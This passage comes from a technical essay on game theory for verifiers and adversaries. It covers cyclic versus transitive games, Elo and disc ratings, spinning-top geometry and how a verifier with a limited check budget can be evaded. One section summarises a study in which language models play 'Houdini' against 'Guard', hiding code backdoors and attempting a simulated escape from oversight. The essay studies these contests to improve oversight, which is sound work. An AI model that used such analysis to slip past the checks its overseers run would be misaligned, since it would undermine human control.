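$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac34&\tfrac14\\\tfrac54&\tfrac34\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&-\tfrac14\\-\tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}.$$

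The squared deviations from the mean of ¾ add up to ¾, and the squared remainders add up to ¼. So one third of the variation counts as "cyclic", although the matrix is nested and has no loop of improving replies.

This happens because adding the effects of the stronger attack (the very subtle error) and the weaker defence (skimming) predicts a success rate of 125%, the bottom left-hand entry of the fitted matrix. The real rate is capped at 100%, so the shortfall goes into the remainder. The remainder is a half-size version of matching pennies, which is the only shape a remainder can have in a two-by-two table.

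### How much remainder makes a loop?

Suppose a game has two attacks and two defences, with row effects $\pm r$, column effects $\pm c$ and remainders $\pm e$. The adversary's preferred attack depends on the defence only if $|e|>|r|$, and the verifier's preferred defence depends on the attack only if $|e|>|c|$. The game has a loop exactly when both conditions hold. A remainder share of one third or less therefore rules out a loop, and a share above one half guarantees one. In the small ladder, $|r|$, $|c|$ and $|e|$ are all ¼, so the remainder share is exactly one third, the largest share that rules out a loop.

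In larger matrices, the remainder's share of the variation is much less informative. It is exactly one third for a full ladder of any length, in which each attack beats one more defence than the attack below it. It can be far higher in other nested matrices. If only one of ten attacks works, and only against one of ten defences, the share is 82%, but the game still has no cycle.

The opposite also happens. Here are success rates for a game with a mild loop in one corner:

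| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Careless defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack 1** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| **Attack 2** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **Feeble attack** | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The remainder is less than 5% of the variation, yet the game has no pure equilibrium, and alternating best responses cycle endlessly through the top left-hand corner of the matrix. Most of the ranking comes from the feeble attack and the careless defence, neither of which a sensible player would use. Adding bad strategies to a matrix makes a game look more transitive without removing the cycle among the strategies that competent players use.

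A remainder of exactly zero rules out loops. Switching from one attack to another then changes the payoff by the same amount against every defence, and the same holds for switches of defence, so each side can only move up its own ranking. If the remainder is not zero, the game may or may not have loops, even when the remainder is small.

### Potential and harmonic games

A more general version of this split does not require the game to be symmetric or zero-sum. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) starts from the graph of all pairs of strategies and labels each arrow with the amount the switching player gains. It then divides any finite game into three parts.

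- The *potential* part is one in which every gain is a difference in height. There is a number for each position, and a player's gain from any switch is the rise in that number.
- In the *harmonic* part, the gains flowing into each position equal the gains flowing out, as with water circulating in a closed system of pipes.
- The *nonstrategic* part consists of payoffs that a player receives because of the opponent's choice alone. They affect how well off the player is, but never what it should do.

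A game with no harmonic part is a *potential game*. Each improving reply raises the potential, so a series of them must stop at a pure equilibrium. Candogan and colleagues show that *harmonic games*, which have no potential part, almost never have a pure equilibrium but always have one in which every player chooses among all their strategies with equal probability. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are both harmonic. For rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, their formulas give the same split as the ratings did. The harmonic part is the ordinary game with each win worth the average of the three stakes.

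The row and column effects of an attacker–defender matrix form a potential game with height $r_i-c_j$. A better attack raises the height, and so does a defence that concedes less. What about the remainder? With $m$ attacks and $n$ defences, the net gain flowing into the position $(i,j)$ is

$$\sum_{k}(e_{ij}-e_{kj})+\sum_{l}(e_{il}-e_{ij})=(m-n)\,e_{ij},$$

because the remainders sum to zero along rows and columns. This vanishes everywhere when $m=n$, so in a square matrix the remainder is exactly the harmonic part. In any other shape the match is only approximate. Candogan and colleagues' method would then reclassify a fraction $|m-n|/(m+n)$ of the remainder as potential, which is half of it for 30 attacks and 10 defences. That has nothing to do with how the contest works. It happens because the side with more strategies has more possible switches, and so contributes more arrows to the graph.

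### Potentialness as a forecast

Could the relative size of the two parts predict whether learning settles down? Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, tested this idea. To compute the *potentialness* of a game, they list the gain from every possible single switch, find the potential game whose gains come closest to that list, and subtract. This leaves a potential list and a harmonic list. They measure the length of each as the square root of its sum of squares, and define

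$$P=\frac{\text{length of potential list}}{\text{length of potential list}+\text{length of harmonic list}}.$$

A harmonic game scores 0 and a potential game scores 1. Among the textbook games tested, matching pennies scores 0.00 and the prisoner's dilemma scores 1.00. The Shapley game, a three-by-three game on which learning algorithms are known to fail, scores 0.36.

They then generated a million random games for each combination of player and strategy counts. They ran online mirror descent on these games, a learning rule that gradually shifts probability towards strategies with high current payoffs. Games with a potentialness below 0.4 rarely converged, and games above 0.6 mostly did. Games with higher scores were also more likely to have a strict pure equilibrium, where any player who deviates does worse. This kind of algorithm can settle only at such an equilibrium.

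The score has several weaknesses as a predictor of whether a verifier and its adversary will settle. The convergence rates cover only games with a strict pure equilibrium, where play is already known to have somewhere to settle. The players' payoffs were drawn independently, whereas in a zero-sum game one side's payoffs determine the other's. Bichler and colleagues also found that games with similar scores differed widely in how often they converged from random starting points, so the score describes the average over many games better than it describes any single game.

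The examples above show that a single game can behave very differently from what its potentialness suggests. For a square zero-sum matrix, potentialness follows directly from the shares of variation. Every full ladder scores exactly 0.5, in the middle of the uncertain range. Improving replies can't loop in the ten-by-ten matrix with one successful attack, even though it scores only 0.25. The game with the mild loop has no pure equilibrium, despite its score of 0.76. Potentialness measures how much of the incentive to switch fits a single scale, and even a small remainder can contain a loop.

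### Transitive but not additive

The same trouble affects the most popular rating system. Arpad Elo devised the Elo score for chess, and it is now common in computer games and in comparisons of AI systems. It assumes that the probability of $i$ beating $j$ depends only on the difference between two ratings:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=u_i-u_j.$$

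The left side of the second equation is the *log-odds*, so Elo games are additive in log-odds. This is a strong requirement. If Ann beats Bob three times out of four, and Bob beats Cem three times out of four, the odds multiply, so Ann must beat Cem nine times out of ten.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) point out in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that a game can have a clear ranking without meeting this requirement. They use the looser definition of a transitive game, which depends only on who usually beats whom, not on the margins. Balduzzi and colleagues' definition requires additivity, so it counts any irregularity in the margins as cyclic. The small ladder's remainder of one third is an attacker–defender example of irregular margins being mistaken for a cycle.

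Bertrand and colleagues' example has three players. Player 1 beats each of the others with probability $\gamma$, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability $\delta$. Both probabilities are above one half, so the ranking is 1, 2, 3. Suppose player 1 wins narrowly and player 2 beats player 3 almost every time, with $\gamma=0.55$ and $\delta=0.95$. Elo ranks players by total score when everyone has played everyone equally often. Player 1 averages 1.10 wins from two matches and player 2 averages 1.40, so Elo ranks player 2 first. The fitted ratings predict that player 2 will beat player 1 about 61% of the time, but player 1 actually wins 55% of their matches. In general, Elo ranks player 2 above player 1 whenever $\delta>3\gamma-1$, which for a $\delta$ close to 1 means any $\gamma$ below about two thirds.

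Their remedy gives each player two numbers instead of one and uses the disc game for the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=u_iv_j-v_iu_j.$$

If every $v_i$ equals 1, this is Elo again. If the $v_i$ are all positive, the right-hand side equals $v_iv_j\,(u_i/v_i-u_j/v_j)$. Bertrand and colleagues interpret $u_i/v_i$ as a player's strength and $v_i$ as its consistency, meaning how reliably it beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones. A player with the greatest strength but low consistency beats everyone narrowly, as player 1 does.

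A disc game can be transitive, depending on whether the *convex hull* of the players' points (the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around them) contains the origin. If the origin is outside, all the players lie within less than half a turn of each other, and their order by angle ranks them from best to worst. If it is inside, the order by angle has no starting point, and a single cycle runs through all the players. Bertrand and colleagues prove that these are the only two possibilities, leaving aside the borderline case in which the origin lies exactly on the hull's boundary.

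One disc is enough for any three players. Larger tables need a sum of several discs, up to half as many as there are players, and at most one of these can be transitive. In a transitive disc, one can rotate the axes so that every player's $v_i$ is positive. A second transitive disc would give another list of positive numbers, but the standard decomposition uses only orthogonal lists, and two positive lists can't be orthogonal because their dot product is positive.

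The hull test separates the two small attacker–defender examples more cleanly than the remainder share did. The theory also works with payoffs in place of log-odds, which are infinite when a win is certain. When everyone plays both roles, matching pennies gives four points surrounding the origin. The small ladder gives three points on one side of the origin and a fourth at the origin, for the player who draws with everybody. This is the borderline case, but no cycle includes that player.

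Bertrand and colleagues also tried their method on 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Using only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, they recovered a fully transitive disc. StarCraft looked less transitive, even with more than 200 games per pair. They also hid a fifth of the entries in payoff tables from games played by programs, then predicted the missing values. The disc method usually predicted them better than Elo, most clearly in games known to be cyclic. The gain on the StarCraft data was modest.

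They call a game transitive when its *largest* disc is transitive, so a game with this label may still have loops in its smaller discs, like the mild loop above, which accounted for 5% of the variation.

### One rating per overseer

Elo scores have already reached the contest between AI systems and their overseers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to get round it. In one game, for instance, the Houdini hides a backdoor in a computer program and the Guard inspects the code. Each model played both parts against the other models and received two ratings, $E_G$ as a Guard and $E_H$ as a Houdini. The predicted probability that the Guard wins is

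$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}},$$

so a Guard rated 400 points above a Houdini should win ten times out of eleven.

This is the row-and-column model in log-odds, with no term for particular pairings. Log-odds are probably the better scale. Suppose a weak attack succeeds 90% of the time against a weak defence and 50% against a strong one, while a strong attack succeeds 98.8% and 90% of the time, respectively. These four numbers are additive in log-odds, but an additive model of the plain success rates leaves 17% of their variance unexplained. Some apparent cyclic parts therefore come only from using the wrong scale.

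The ratings also avoid the mistake in the three-player example. Attacks never meet each other, so in a complete table an attack that does better against every defence always has the higher total and the higher rating. But the ratings can't represent an attack that does better than another against some defences and worse against others. For matching pennies, the fitted ratings would all be equal and the model would predict a 50% chance of winning each match, although each one is a certain win or a certain loss. The model also predicts that a higher-rated Guard does better against every Houdini, so replacing a Guard with a higher-rated one always looks like an improvement, even if the new Guard has a blind spot that the old one lacked.

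This may not matter much for Engels and colleagues' question, which was how oversight changes as models become more capable in general. They found, for example, that more capable models were much better Houdinis in the backdoor game but hardly better Guards. They prompted their models to play and did not train them against each other, so no Houdini could specialise in one Guard's weakness. The models also used roughly similar strategies in the simulated escape scenario.

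The assumption matters more in Engels and colleagues' estimates for chains of oversight, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. They multiply the predicted probabilities of success at each step. For a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first Guard and the last Houdini, they get 9.4% to 51.7%, depending on the game. A single bad pairing could change the product a great deal. Three steps at 90% give 73%, but if one Guard is weak against the particular model it supervises and succeeds only 30% of the time, the chain succeeds 24% of the time. They published the win rates for every pair of models, so anyone can subtract the ratings' predictions and examine the differences.

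## The spinning-top picture of real games

The size of a game's cyclic part doesn't show which strategies cycle. In the game with the mild loop, for example, only the competent strategies cycled. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues proposed that the games people actually play follow a different pattern, in which the best strategies hardly cycle.

The spinning-top picture arranges all the strategies of a game inside a solid body. A strategy's height is its general strength, and the body's width at that height is the amount of cycling among strategies of similar strength. The hypothesis is that the body is shaped like a spinning top, narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow again at the top. If this also held for verifiers and adversaries, a pair that was cycling through strategies might escape the cycle by getting stronger.

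### Reasons for the shape

Czarnecki and colleagues start from what makes a game worth playing. Players have to be able to improve, which gives the spinning top its height, and they want a choice of styles at any given skill level, which gives it width.

The middle is wide because there are many ways to be mediocre. One chess player knows the openings but bungles the endgame, another attacks well but defends badly, and who wins depends on which player exploits the other's weakness. Few styles remain near perfect play because most have a flaw that a strong opponent will punish. The bottom is also narrow, with the very worst strategies about as rare as the very best, because losing as reliably as possible takes skill. A player has to recognise the good moves in order to avoid them.

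*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), a study of the Chinese board game xiangqi, restates the strict form of the hypothesis, which divides a game's strategies into layers so that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. The layers grow in size from the bottom up to some point, then shrink. Any game meets this definition if all its strategies go into one layer, so the definition is informative only for games with many layers.

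### Long cycles from coded openings

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the middle of the spinning top can be extremely wide by constructing a long cycle of players who use their opening moves as a code.

1. Number the strategies, and give each one a sequence of opening moves that spells out its number.
2. Draw up a table that prescribes a result for every pair of numbers. For a cycle, let each strategy beat the next one and the last beat the first.
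3. When two strategies meet, each plays its own opening and reads the other's number from the other's moves.
4. Both look up the prescribed result and play it out. If necessary, the designated loser throws the game.

The second step works with any table of wins, draws and losses, so the number of strategies depends only on how much the players can signal while the result is still open. A game is *n-bit communicative* if each player can send the other $n$ bits while a win and a loss are both still possible. Since $n$ bits can distinguish $2^n$ numbers, such a game contains a cycle of $2^n$ strategies, rounded down to a whole number.

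Tic-tac-toe is 5.58-bit communicative, which is enough for a cycle of 47 strategies. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues give a lower bound of 1,000 bits, which implies a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. These bits could come from the order in which players place their stones. If each player keeps to a separate 180-point half of the board and stops when 20 points there are still empty, each can place stones in $180!/20!$ different orders, or about $2^{1033}$. The result stays open throughout because either player can still resign.

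These strategies are weak and artificial because they follow a table that requires them to lose games they could have won. Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the thick middle of the top, above strategies designed to lose and far below competent ones. The theorem therefore proves that long cycles exist somewhere in the game, but not that good players will ever encounter one.

The argument for long cycles also applies to almost any game with enough moves. One reviewer raised this point in the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published alongside *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. Even in a long game tree with random final results, players could signal first and then steer to a prescribed result, so long cycles can't be what makes real games interesting. The reviewer added that the paper had no theory of how the amount of cycling changes with strength, which is what the spinning top is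 about.

### Nash clustering

To measure the width at each height, Czarnecki and colleagues use *Nash clustering*, which sorts a list of strategies into groups by repeatedly solving the game:

1. Compute an equilibrium of the game between all the strategies on the list.
2. Put every strategy that the equilibrium plays with positive probability into the first cluster.
3. Delete those strategies, solve the remaining game, and put the strategies used in its equilibrium into the second cluster.
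4. Continue until no strategies are left.

A game can have several equilibria, and the clusters depend on which one the analyst picks. Li and colleagues use the maximum-entropy equilibrium, which is unique and spreads the probability as evenly as possible.

Here is an example with five players of a board game. Expert beats everybody. Bold beats Patient, Patient beats Tricky, and Tricky beats Bold. Novice loses to almost everyone but has memorised one trap that works against Bold.

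| | Expert | Bold | Patient | Tricky | Novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert** | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Bold** | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Patient** | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **Tricky** | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Novice** | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The equilibrium of the full game is to play Expert every time, so the first cluster contains only Expert. In the game between the other four, an even mix of Bold, Patient and Tricky breaks even against each of its own members and averages $\tfrac13(-1+1+1)=\tfrac13$ against Novice. That mix is the equilibrium, so its three strategies form the second cluster. Novice alone forms the third. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, which gives the spinning-top shape, widest in the middle.

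Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the clusters are ordered by strength, meaning that a higher cluster, taken as a group, at least breaks even against any lower one. This holds because an equilibrium mix of a symmetric zero-sum game scores at least zero against every strategy in that game. When the algorithm computes a cluster's mix, all the lower clusters are still in the game, so the mix scores at least zero against each of their members.

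The guarantee applies to the mix as a whole, not to each strategy in it. Novice beats Bold, for example, even though Bold is one cluster higher. Under the strict definition with layers, Bold, Patient, Tricky and Novice would all have to be in the same layer, because a chain of wins leads from each of them to every other.

Only the sizes of the clusters in chess or Go can support the hypothesis, because the order theorem implies that every symmetric zero-sum game has ordered clusters.

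### Nine games

Even small games have far too many strategies to list. In tic-tac-toe, the second player has $8^9$ (about 134 million) ways to choose just the first reply to each of the nine possible openings. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore sampled about 1,000 agents per game, using programs whose strength they could adjust. Some agents ran alpha-beta search, with strength set by how many moves ahead they looked. Others ran Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating many continuations, with strength set by the number of simulations. To fill in the weak end of the spinning top, they added alpha-beta agents that searched for ways to lose.

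They then played the agents against each other, ran Nash clustering on the resulting payoff matrix, and plotted the size of each cluster against its strength. The nine real games were tic-tac-toe, a reversed version in which three in a row loses, Connect Four, Hex on a small board, two small versions each of Go and Quoridor (a game about blocking paths with walls), and the video game StarCraft II. In all of them, the clusters were largest at intermediate strength, as expected.

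StarCraft II is too complex for this kind of search, so its agents came from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. That training rewards winning, so the agents are a poor sample of all the ways to play. A NeurIPS reviewer also noticed that the fitted curve followed the data closely for one Quoridor board but not for AlphaStar.

For comparison, Czarnecki and colleagues included games that theorists invented for study, and several of these did not have the spinning-top shape. It is easy to see why from the clustering algorithm.

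In the *Elo game*, the difference between two strategies' ratings determines the result. The best-rated strategy is always the only one in the equilibrium, so every cluster has one member and the "top" is a vertical line.

The *disc game* has the opposite problem, with width but no height. If the sampled points surround the centre of the disc, some mix of all of them averages to the centre and breaks even against every strategy. The maximum-entropy equilibrium then uses every sampled strategy, so they all form a single cluster.

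*Colonel Blotto* is less extreme. Two commanders each divide a fixed number of troops between several battlefields without seeing the other's choice. The larger force takes each field, and whoever takes more fields wins. Suppose each side has six troops and there are three fields. Then (3, 3, 0) beats (2, 2, 2) by taking the first two fields, but loses to (4, 1, 1), which takes the first and third. (2, 2, 2) beats (4, 1, 1) by taking the last two, which completes the cycle. Blotto isn't purely cyclic, because some strategies are bad, such as sending everyone to one field. But every division loses to some other, so playing well requires choosing among several divisions at random, and the game has no narrow top.

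Bertrand and colleagues later analysed the same payoff matrices with their disc method. For Go and AlphaStar, the largest component was a ranking. They list Blotto and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, among the cyclic games. These results agree with the spinning-top study on which games have a strong vertical axis, but a test of the largest component can't show where along that axis the remaining cycles are.

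### Would any payoff matrix look like this?

One reviewer asked whether a matrix of random winners would produce the same bell curve. The answer depends on how one measures the cycling.

A popular measure counts the rock-paper-scissors cycles that each strategy belongs to. Each cycle must contain one strategy that the given strategy beats and one that beats it, so a strategy that beats $w$ others and loses to $l$ belongs to at most $w\times l$ cycles. With 100 opponents and no draws, this limit is 2,500 for a strategy that beats 50 of them, 900 for one that beats 90, and zero for one that beats all 100. A plot of these cycle counts against win rate must therefore fall to zero at both ends in any game, so a bulge in the middle is very weak evidence for the hypothesis.

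Nash clusters are a better test. If a coin toss decided every match, each set with an odd number of strategies would be equally likely to form the first cluster, so that cluster would contain about half of the strategies on average. The results among the remaining strategies would still be random, so the second cluster would contain about half of those. A thousand strategies would therefore give clusters of roughly 500, 250, 125 and so on, forming a funnel that is widest at the top.

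But random games do have the spinning-top shape when their strategies also have a ranking. In an appendix, Czarnecki and colleagues studied random games in which each strategy has a randomly drawn strength and each pairing adds a random deviation. The reviewer took this to show that any game with both a transitive and a cyclic component will have the shape, and asked whether random games with many moves also have both components. If they do, the shape has little to do with skill or with human taste in games. Another reviewer found it hard to imagine a game of skill with any other shape, because one would expect few strategies to be very weak or very strong.

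NeurIPS accepted the paper as a borderline case, on the grounds that its perspective might spark new ideas.

### What the sample decides

Cluster sizes also depend on which strategies the researcher collects. If we add two copies of Expert to the five players above, the three Experts share the first cluster because they draw with each other. The sizes become 3, 3 and 1, so the top is no longer narrow, even though the copies add no new strategy. A sample with many mid-strength agents and few very strong ones tends to have its largest clusters in the middle. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't sample strategies uniformly, and claim only decent coverage of the range of strength.

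Some of the agents were built to lose. One reviewer objected that nobody would design such agents in practice, and that random play might be a more natural lower limit. Without the agents built to lose, the bottom of the spinning top could well be missing.

Similarity between strategies matters even more than their number. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) describes each competitor by a list of numerical traits and assumes that small changes in the traits change the results slightly and smoothly. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region, and a payoff that is linear in the traits is a difference between two ratings. If $\kappa$ is the spread of the traits in the population, the mean squared size of the transitive part shrinks like $\kappa^2$ and that of the cyclic part at least as fast as $\kappa^4$. Halving the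 spread divides the first by 4 and the second by at least 16. As the spread approaches zero, so does the probability that the population contains any cycle.

However, if the population gathers at a point where no small change of traits gives an advantage, the linear term vanishes. The two parts can then shrink at the same rate, and cycles can survive no matter how similar the competitors become. Cebra and Strang expect this at an equilibrium in the interior of the trait space, provided there is more than one trait.

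In the disc game, points in a small patch away from the centre form a perfect ranking, but points in an equally small patch around the centre, where the equilibrium is, beat each other in cycles, as they do on the full disc.

Cebra and Strang's theory may explain the narrow top, since strong players might cycle little because they play alike. But the exception means that similar strong players can still cycle. The theory also makes a clean ranking in a sample harder to interpret. Fifty saved versions of a single verifier are likely to be similar, so they could rank cleanly even if a more varied set would cycle.

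### Human players

Records of human games avoid the problem of artificial agents. For *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) collected more than a billion games from two online chess sites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and sampled 120,000 games for each month they studied. They grouped players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as one strategy, because most pairs of players never meet. The payoff between two bands was the average result of the games between their members.

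They found the spinning-top shape in both cluster sizes and counts of rock-paper-scissors cycles. Cycling was greatest at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, roughly the level of a regular club player, and the largest clusters never had many more than 50 members. They also found that players improve more slowly at ratings with more cycling. This fits the idea that a player in the wide part of the top can keep changing style without getting better, though many other things slow players down at that stage.

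Grouping players into rating bands is a serious weakness. Each band contains people with all kinds of styles, and averaging over them removes most of the differences that would cause real cycles. Chance can also easily create false cycles. With 100 bands, there would be 4,950 pairs of bands and, if the games were spread evenly, about 24 games per pair. On a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, the average of 24 results has a standard error of up to 0.2. The Elo formula predicts an average of only 0.06 for players 20 points apart, so luck would reverse many of the results between neighbouring bands.

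Where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the result the Elo formula predicts. These invented results follow the ranking perfectly. If the gaps are most common among very weak and very strong players, who are rare, the method will make both ends of the top look narrower than they are. The journal version of *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* mentions the related problem that Lichess uses a different rating system, with its own formula for predicting results.

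Li and colleagues applied the same method to just over 10,000 human games of xiangqi. The largest clusters were again in the middle of the rating range, and rock-paper-scissors cycles were most common among bands that won 40% to 60% of the time. With so few games, chance could distort these results even more than those of the chess study. The limit of $w\times l$ would also make cycles most common among those bands in almost any data.

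Their other evidence comes from three versions of one xiangqi program, saved at different points in its self-play training. The first beat the second in 62% of games, and the second beat the third in 54%. Li and colleagues also report that the second beat the first in 63%, which contradicts the 62% figure. Presumably they meant that the third beat the first, which would complete the cycle. They played at least 100 games per pair. With exactly 100, a result of 54% is less than one standard error away from even, so the second version's lead over the third may be due to luck, and the cycle depends on it.

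Bertrand and colleagues found that elite online chess players form a ranking, which is better evidence for a narrow top. They compared individual players who had met many times, so their result is much less affected by noise and doesn't depend on invented results. They didn't test weaker players in the same way, so their data can't show whether the middle is wider.

### Verifiers and adversaries

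None of these studies examined a game in which an attacker and a defender have separate sets of strategies. One NeurIPS reviewer suspected that the results for board games might not transfer to strategic interactions in general.

Cluster sizes need careful interpretation, because in win–lose contests a large cluster may only mean that many players draw. To use Nash clustering on a verifier and its adversary, one can let each player hold one attack and one defence, as before. The two-check game then correctly has a single cluster of four players, since all four form a cycle. But the ladder of hidden errors, with its three attacks and three defences, has clusters of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 from the top down, if one uses the maximum-entropy equilibrium, even though it has no cycles. The largest cluster, at the top, contains the three players who use the line-by-line audit. They draw with each other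 because no attack gets past any of them.

The long-cycle theorem does not guarantee a non-trivial cycle in the simplest contests. When an adversary submits one solution and the verifier accepts or rejects it, the verifier sends no information before the verdict, and the verdict is the outcome. Such a contest is therefore 0-bit communicative by definition, and the theorem guarantees a "cycle" of only $2^0=1$ strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues make the same point about one-step games such as rock-paper-scissors; applying it to verifiers is an inference from their definition.

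A game in which the players exchange zero bits can still have cycles, as rock-paper-scissors shows, and the cycles can be long. A verifier could be a list of the solutions it accepts, and choosing these lists freely can produce any payoff matrix, with one row for each wrong solution. But a verifier that accepts a wrong answer because it is on a list is as artificial as a Go player who resigns because of a code. Whether real verifiers cycle in a one-message contest depends on which errors each of them misses.

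A contest with many turns has room for more cycles in principle. Suppose the verifier can ask ten yes-or-no questions before it decides, and the adversary's answers carry at least as much information. Both sides can then send ten bits while acceptance and rejection are still possible, and the coded-opening construction gives 1,024 strategies per side with any pattern of wins, including very long cycles. This is again an inference, and the strategies would again be weak. There is no obvious reason why training that rewards each side for winning would find these cycles.

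The narrow top of the picture would mean that cycling fades as both sides improve. This is the most attractive part of the picture for anyone training a verifier, but it has the least support outside board games. The boards in the nine-game study were small enough for a search program to play perfectly, whereas no one can search through every possible wrong solution. Cebra and Strang note that even in full-sized Go, researchers have found programs that beat superhuman ones but lose to human amateurs.

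## Why stopping one attack can let another back in

During training, a learned verifier can easily pass through two versions with opposite blind spots, most simply because it can't cover every attack at once. Two such versions are enough for a matching-pennies block.

### Two checks out of three

Suppose the verifier of arithmetic solutions knows three checks. It can redo the sums, compare the equations with the wording, or make sure that the answer is in the right units. It has time for two of them, so each defence is easiest to describe by the check it leaves out:

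| | Skip the sums | Skip the wording | Skip the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slip in a false sum** | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Misread the problem** | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Use the wrong units** | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Any two of these attacks and the two defences they beat form a matching-pennies block. For example, the adversary might start with a false sum against a verifier that doesn't check the sums.

1. The verifier starts redoing the sums, and has to drop one of its other checks to make time. Suppose it drops the wording.
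2. The adversary misreads the problem, and gets through.
3. The verifier goes back to the wording and drops the sums.
4. The adversary goes back to the false sum, and gets through.

If the verifier had dropped the units in the third move, the loop could have taken six moves instead of four. In the earlier game with a "do both" option, a good tie-breaking rule ended the contest, but no such rule helps here because every option loses to some other option, as in Colonel Blotto.

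Now let there be $n$ possible flaws, each with its own check, and let the verifier afford $k$ checks per solution. If it runs check $i$ with probability $q_i$, then $q_1+\dots+q_n=k$. The average of these probabilities is $k/n$, so at least one check has a probability of $k/n$ or less. An adversary that knows the probabilities can use the corresponding flaw and succeed at least $1-k/n$ of the time. A verifier that picks its $k$ checks uniformly at random holds every flaw to exactly that rate:

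$$\text{success rate}=1-\frac{k}{n}.$$

The adversary can also guarantee this rate by choosing its flaw uniformly at random, because any list of $k$ checks then catches it with probability $k/n$. It is therefore an equilibrium for both sides to choose uniformly at random. With two checks out of three, a third of the wrong solutions get through, compared with half in the two-check game.

With ten checks and a budget of five, the verifier can split the checks into two fixed lists of five and toss a coin to choose which list to run. It doesn't have to mix over every possible list, because each check still runs half the time.

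When $k=n$, the verifier runs every check, so the adversary's success rate is zero and the loop disappears. But if the adversary keeps finding new kinds of flaw and the budget stays at two checks, the success rate rises from 33% with three kinds of flaw to 80% with ten.

### False alarms use up the budget too

Even a verifier with plenty of time may be unable to run every check, because each check rejects some correct solutions. Suppose each one wrongly rejects 2% of correct solutions, independently of the others. Then $k$ checks reject a fraction $1-0.98^k$ of correct solutions, which is 4.0% for two checks and 5.9% for three. If users tolerate at most 5%, the verifier can run only two of its three checks, and the table above applies again.

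Treating false alarms as a fixed limit on which defences are allowed keeps the game zero-sum. If the verifier's payoff instead includes a penalty for false alarms, the game is no longer strictly zero-sum, but the theorems about zero-sum games still apply. False alarms happen on correct solutions, so the penalty depends only on which checks the verifier runs. Adding the same amount to the adversary's payoff therefore makes the game zero-sum again without changing which attack is best against any defence.

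According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), most spam filters already use deterministic classifiers with thresholds that balance the harm of false alarms against the benefit of detection. In the example, a deterministic verifier lets through every attack aimed at its gap, while a random one with the same false-alarm rate lets through a third.

### A weight that changes sign every round

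A loop can occur even without a budget shortage. Balcan and colleagues analysed a game in which the defender could safely ignore everything the adversary can manipulate, but when the two sides alternate best responses, the defender keeps returning to relying on it.

The defender is a linear classifier that takes numerical features $x_1,\dots,x_d$ and predicts a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ from the sign of the weighted sum $w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d$. Feature $i$ has a mean of $\mu_i$ in one class and $-\mu_i$ in the other, and the features are independent given the label. The adversary can shift each feature of each example by up to a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. A feature is *robust* if $|\mu_i|>\varepsilon$ and *non-robust* if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, in which case the adversary can move its class means to zero or past it.

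The worst shift against a fixed classifier moves each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that, given its weight, lowers the score of the correct class. In one example, a non-robust feature has a mean of 0.1 in class $+1$, the attacker's limit $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, and the classifier starts with a positive weight on the feature.

1. The adversary lowers the feature by 0.3 in class $+1$ and raises it by 0.3 in class $-1$. The mean in class $+1$ is now $-0.2$.
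2. The defender retrains on the shifted data, where a low value indicates class $+1$, and the weight becomes negative.
3. The adversary starts again from the original data and pushes the other way. The mean in class $+1$ is now $0.1+0.3=0.4$.
4. The defender retrains, and the weight becomes positive again.

This is a game of matching pennies in which the attacker chooses whether to push the feature down or up and the defender chooses the sign of its weight. If the feature were robust, with a mean of 0.5, attacks could only move that mean between 0.2 and 0.8. It would stay positive, so the defender would have no reason to change the weight's sign.

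Balcan and colleagues proved only that the new weight can't have the same sign as the old one, so it could be zero. If it is, the worst-case attack doesn't change the feature, the feature's mean returns to 0.1, and the next classifier can benefit from using it again.

To show that the whole classifier can fail to settle, they consider data with one strong feature, which matches the label with probability $p$, and many weak ones, each with a positive mean below $\varepsilon$. The defender minimises the hinge loss, which penalises predictions that are wrong or only barely right, plus a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$ on large weights. The weights never converge if $\varepsilon>2\mu_j$ for every weak feature, the variances are bounded, and

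$$p<1-\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma}{m}+\frac{\lambda}{2m^2}\right)-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\lambda}},\qquad m=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\mu_j^2},$$

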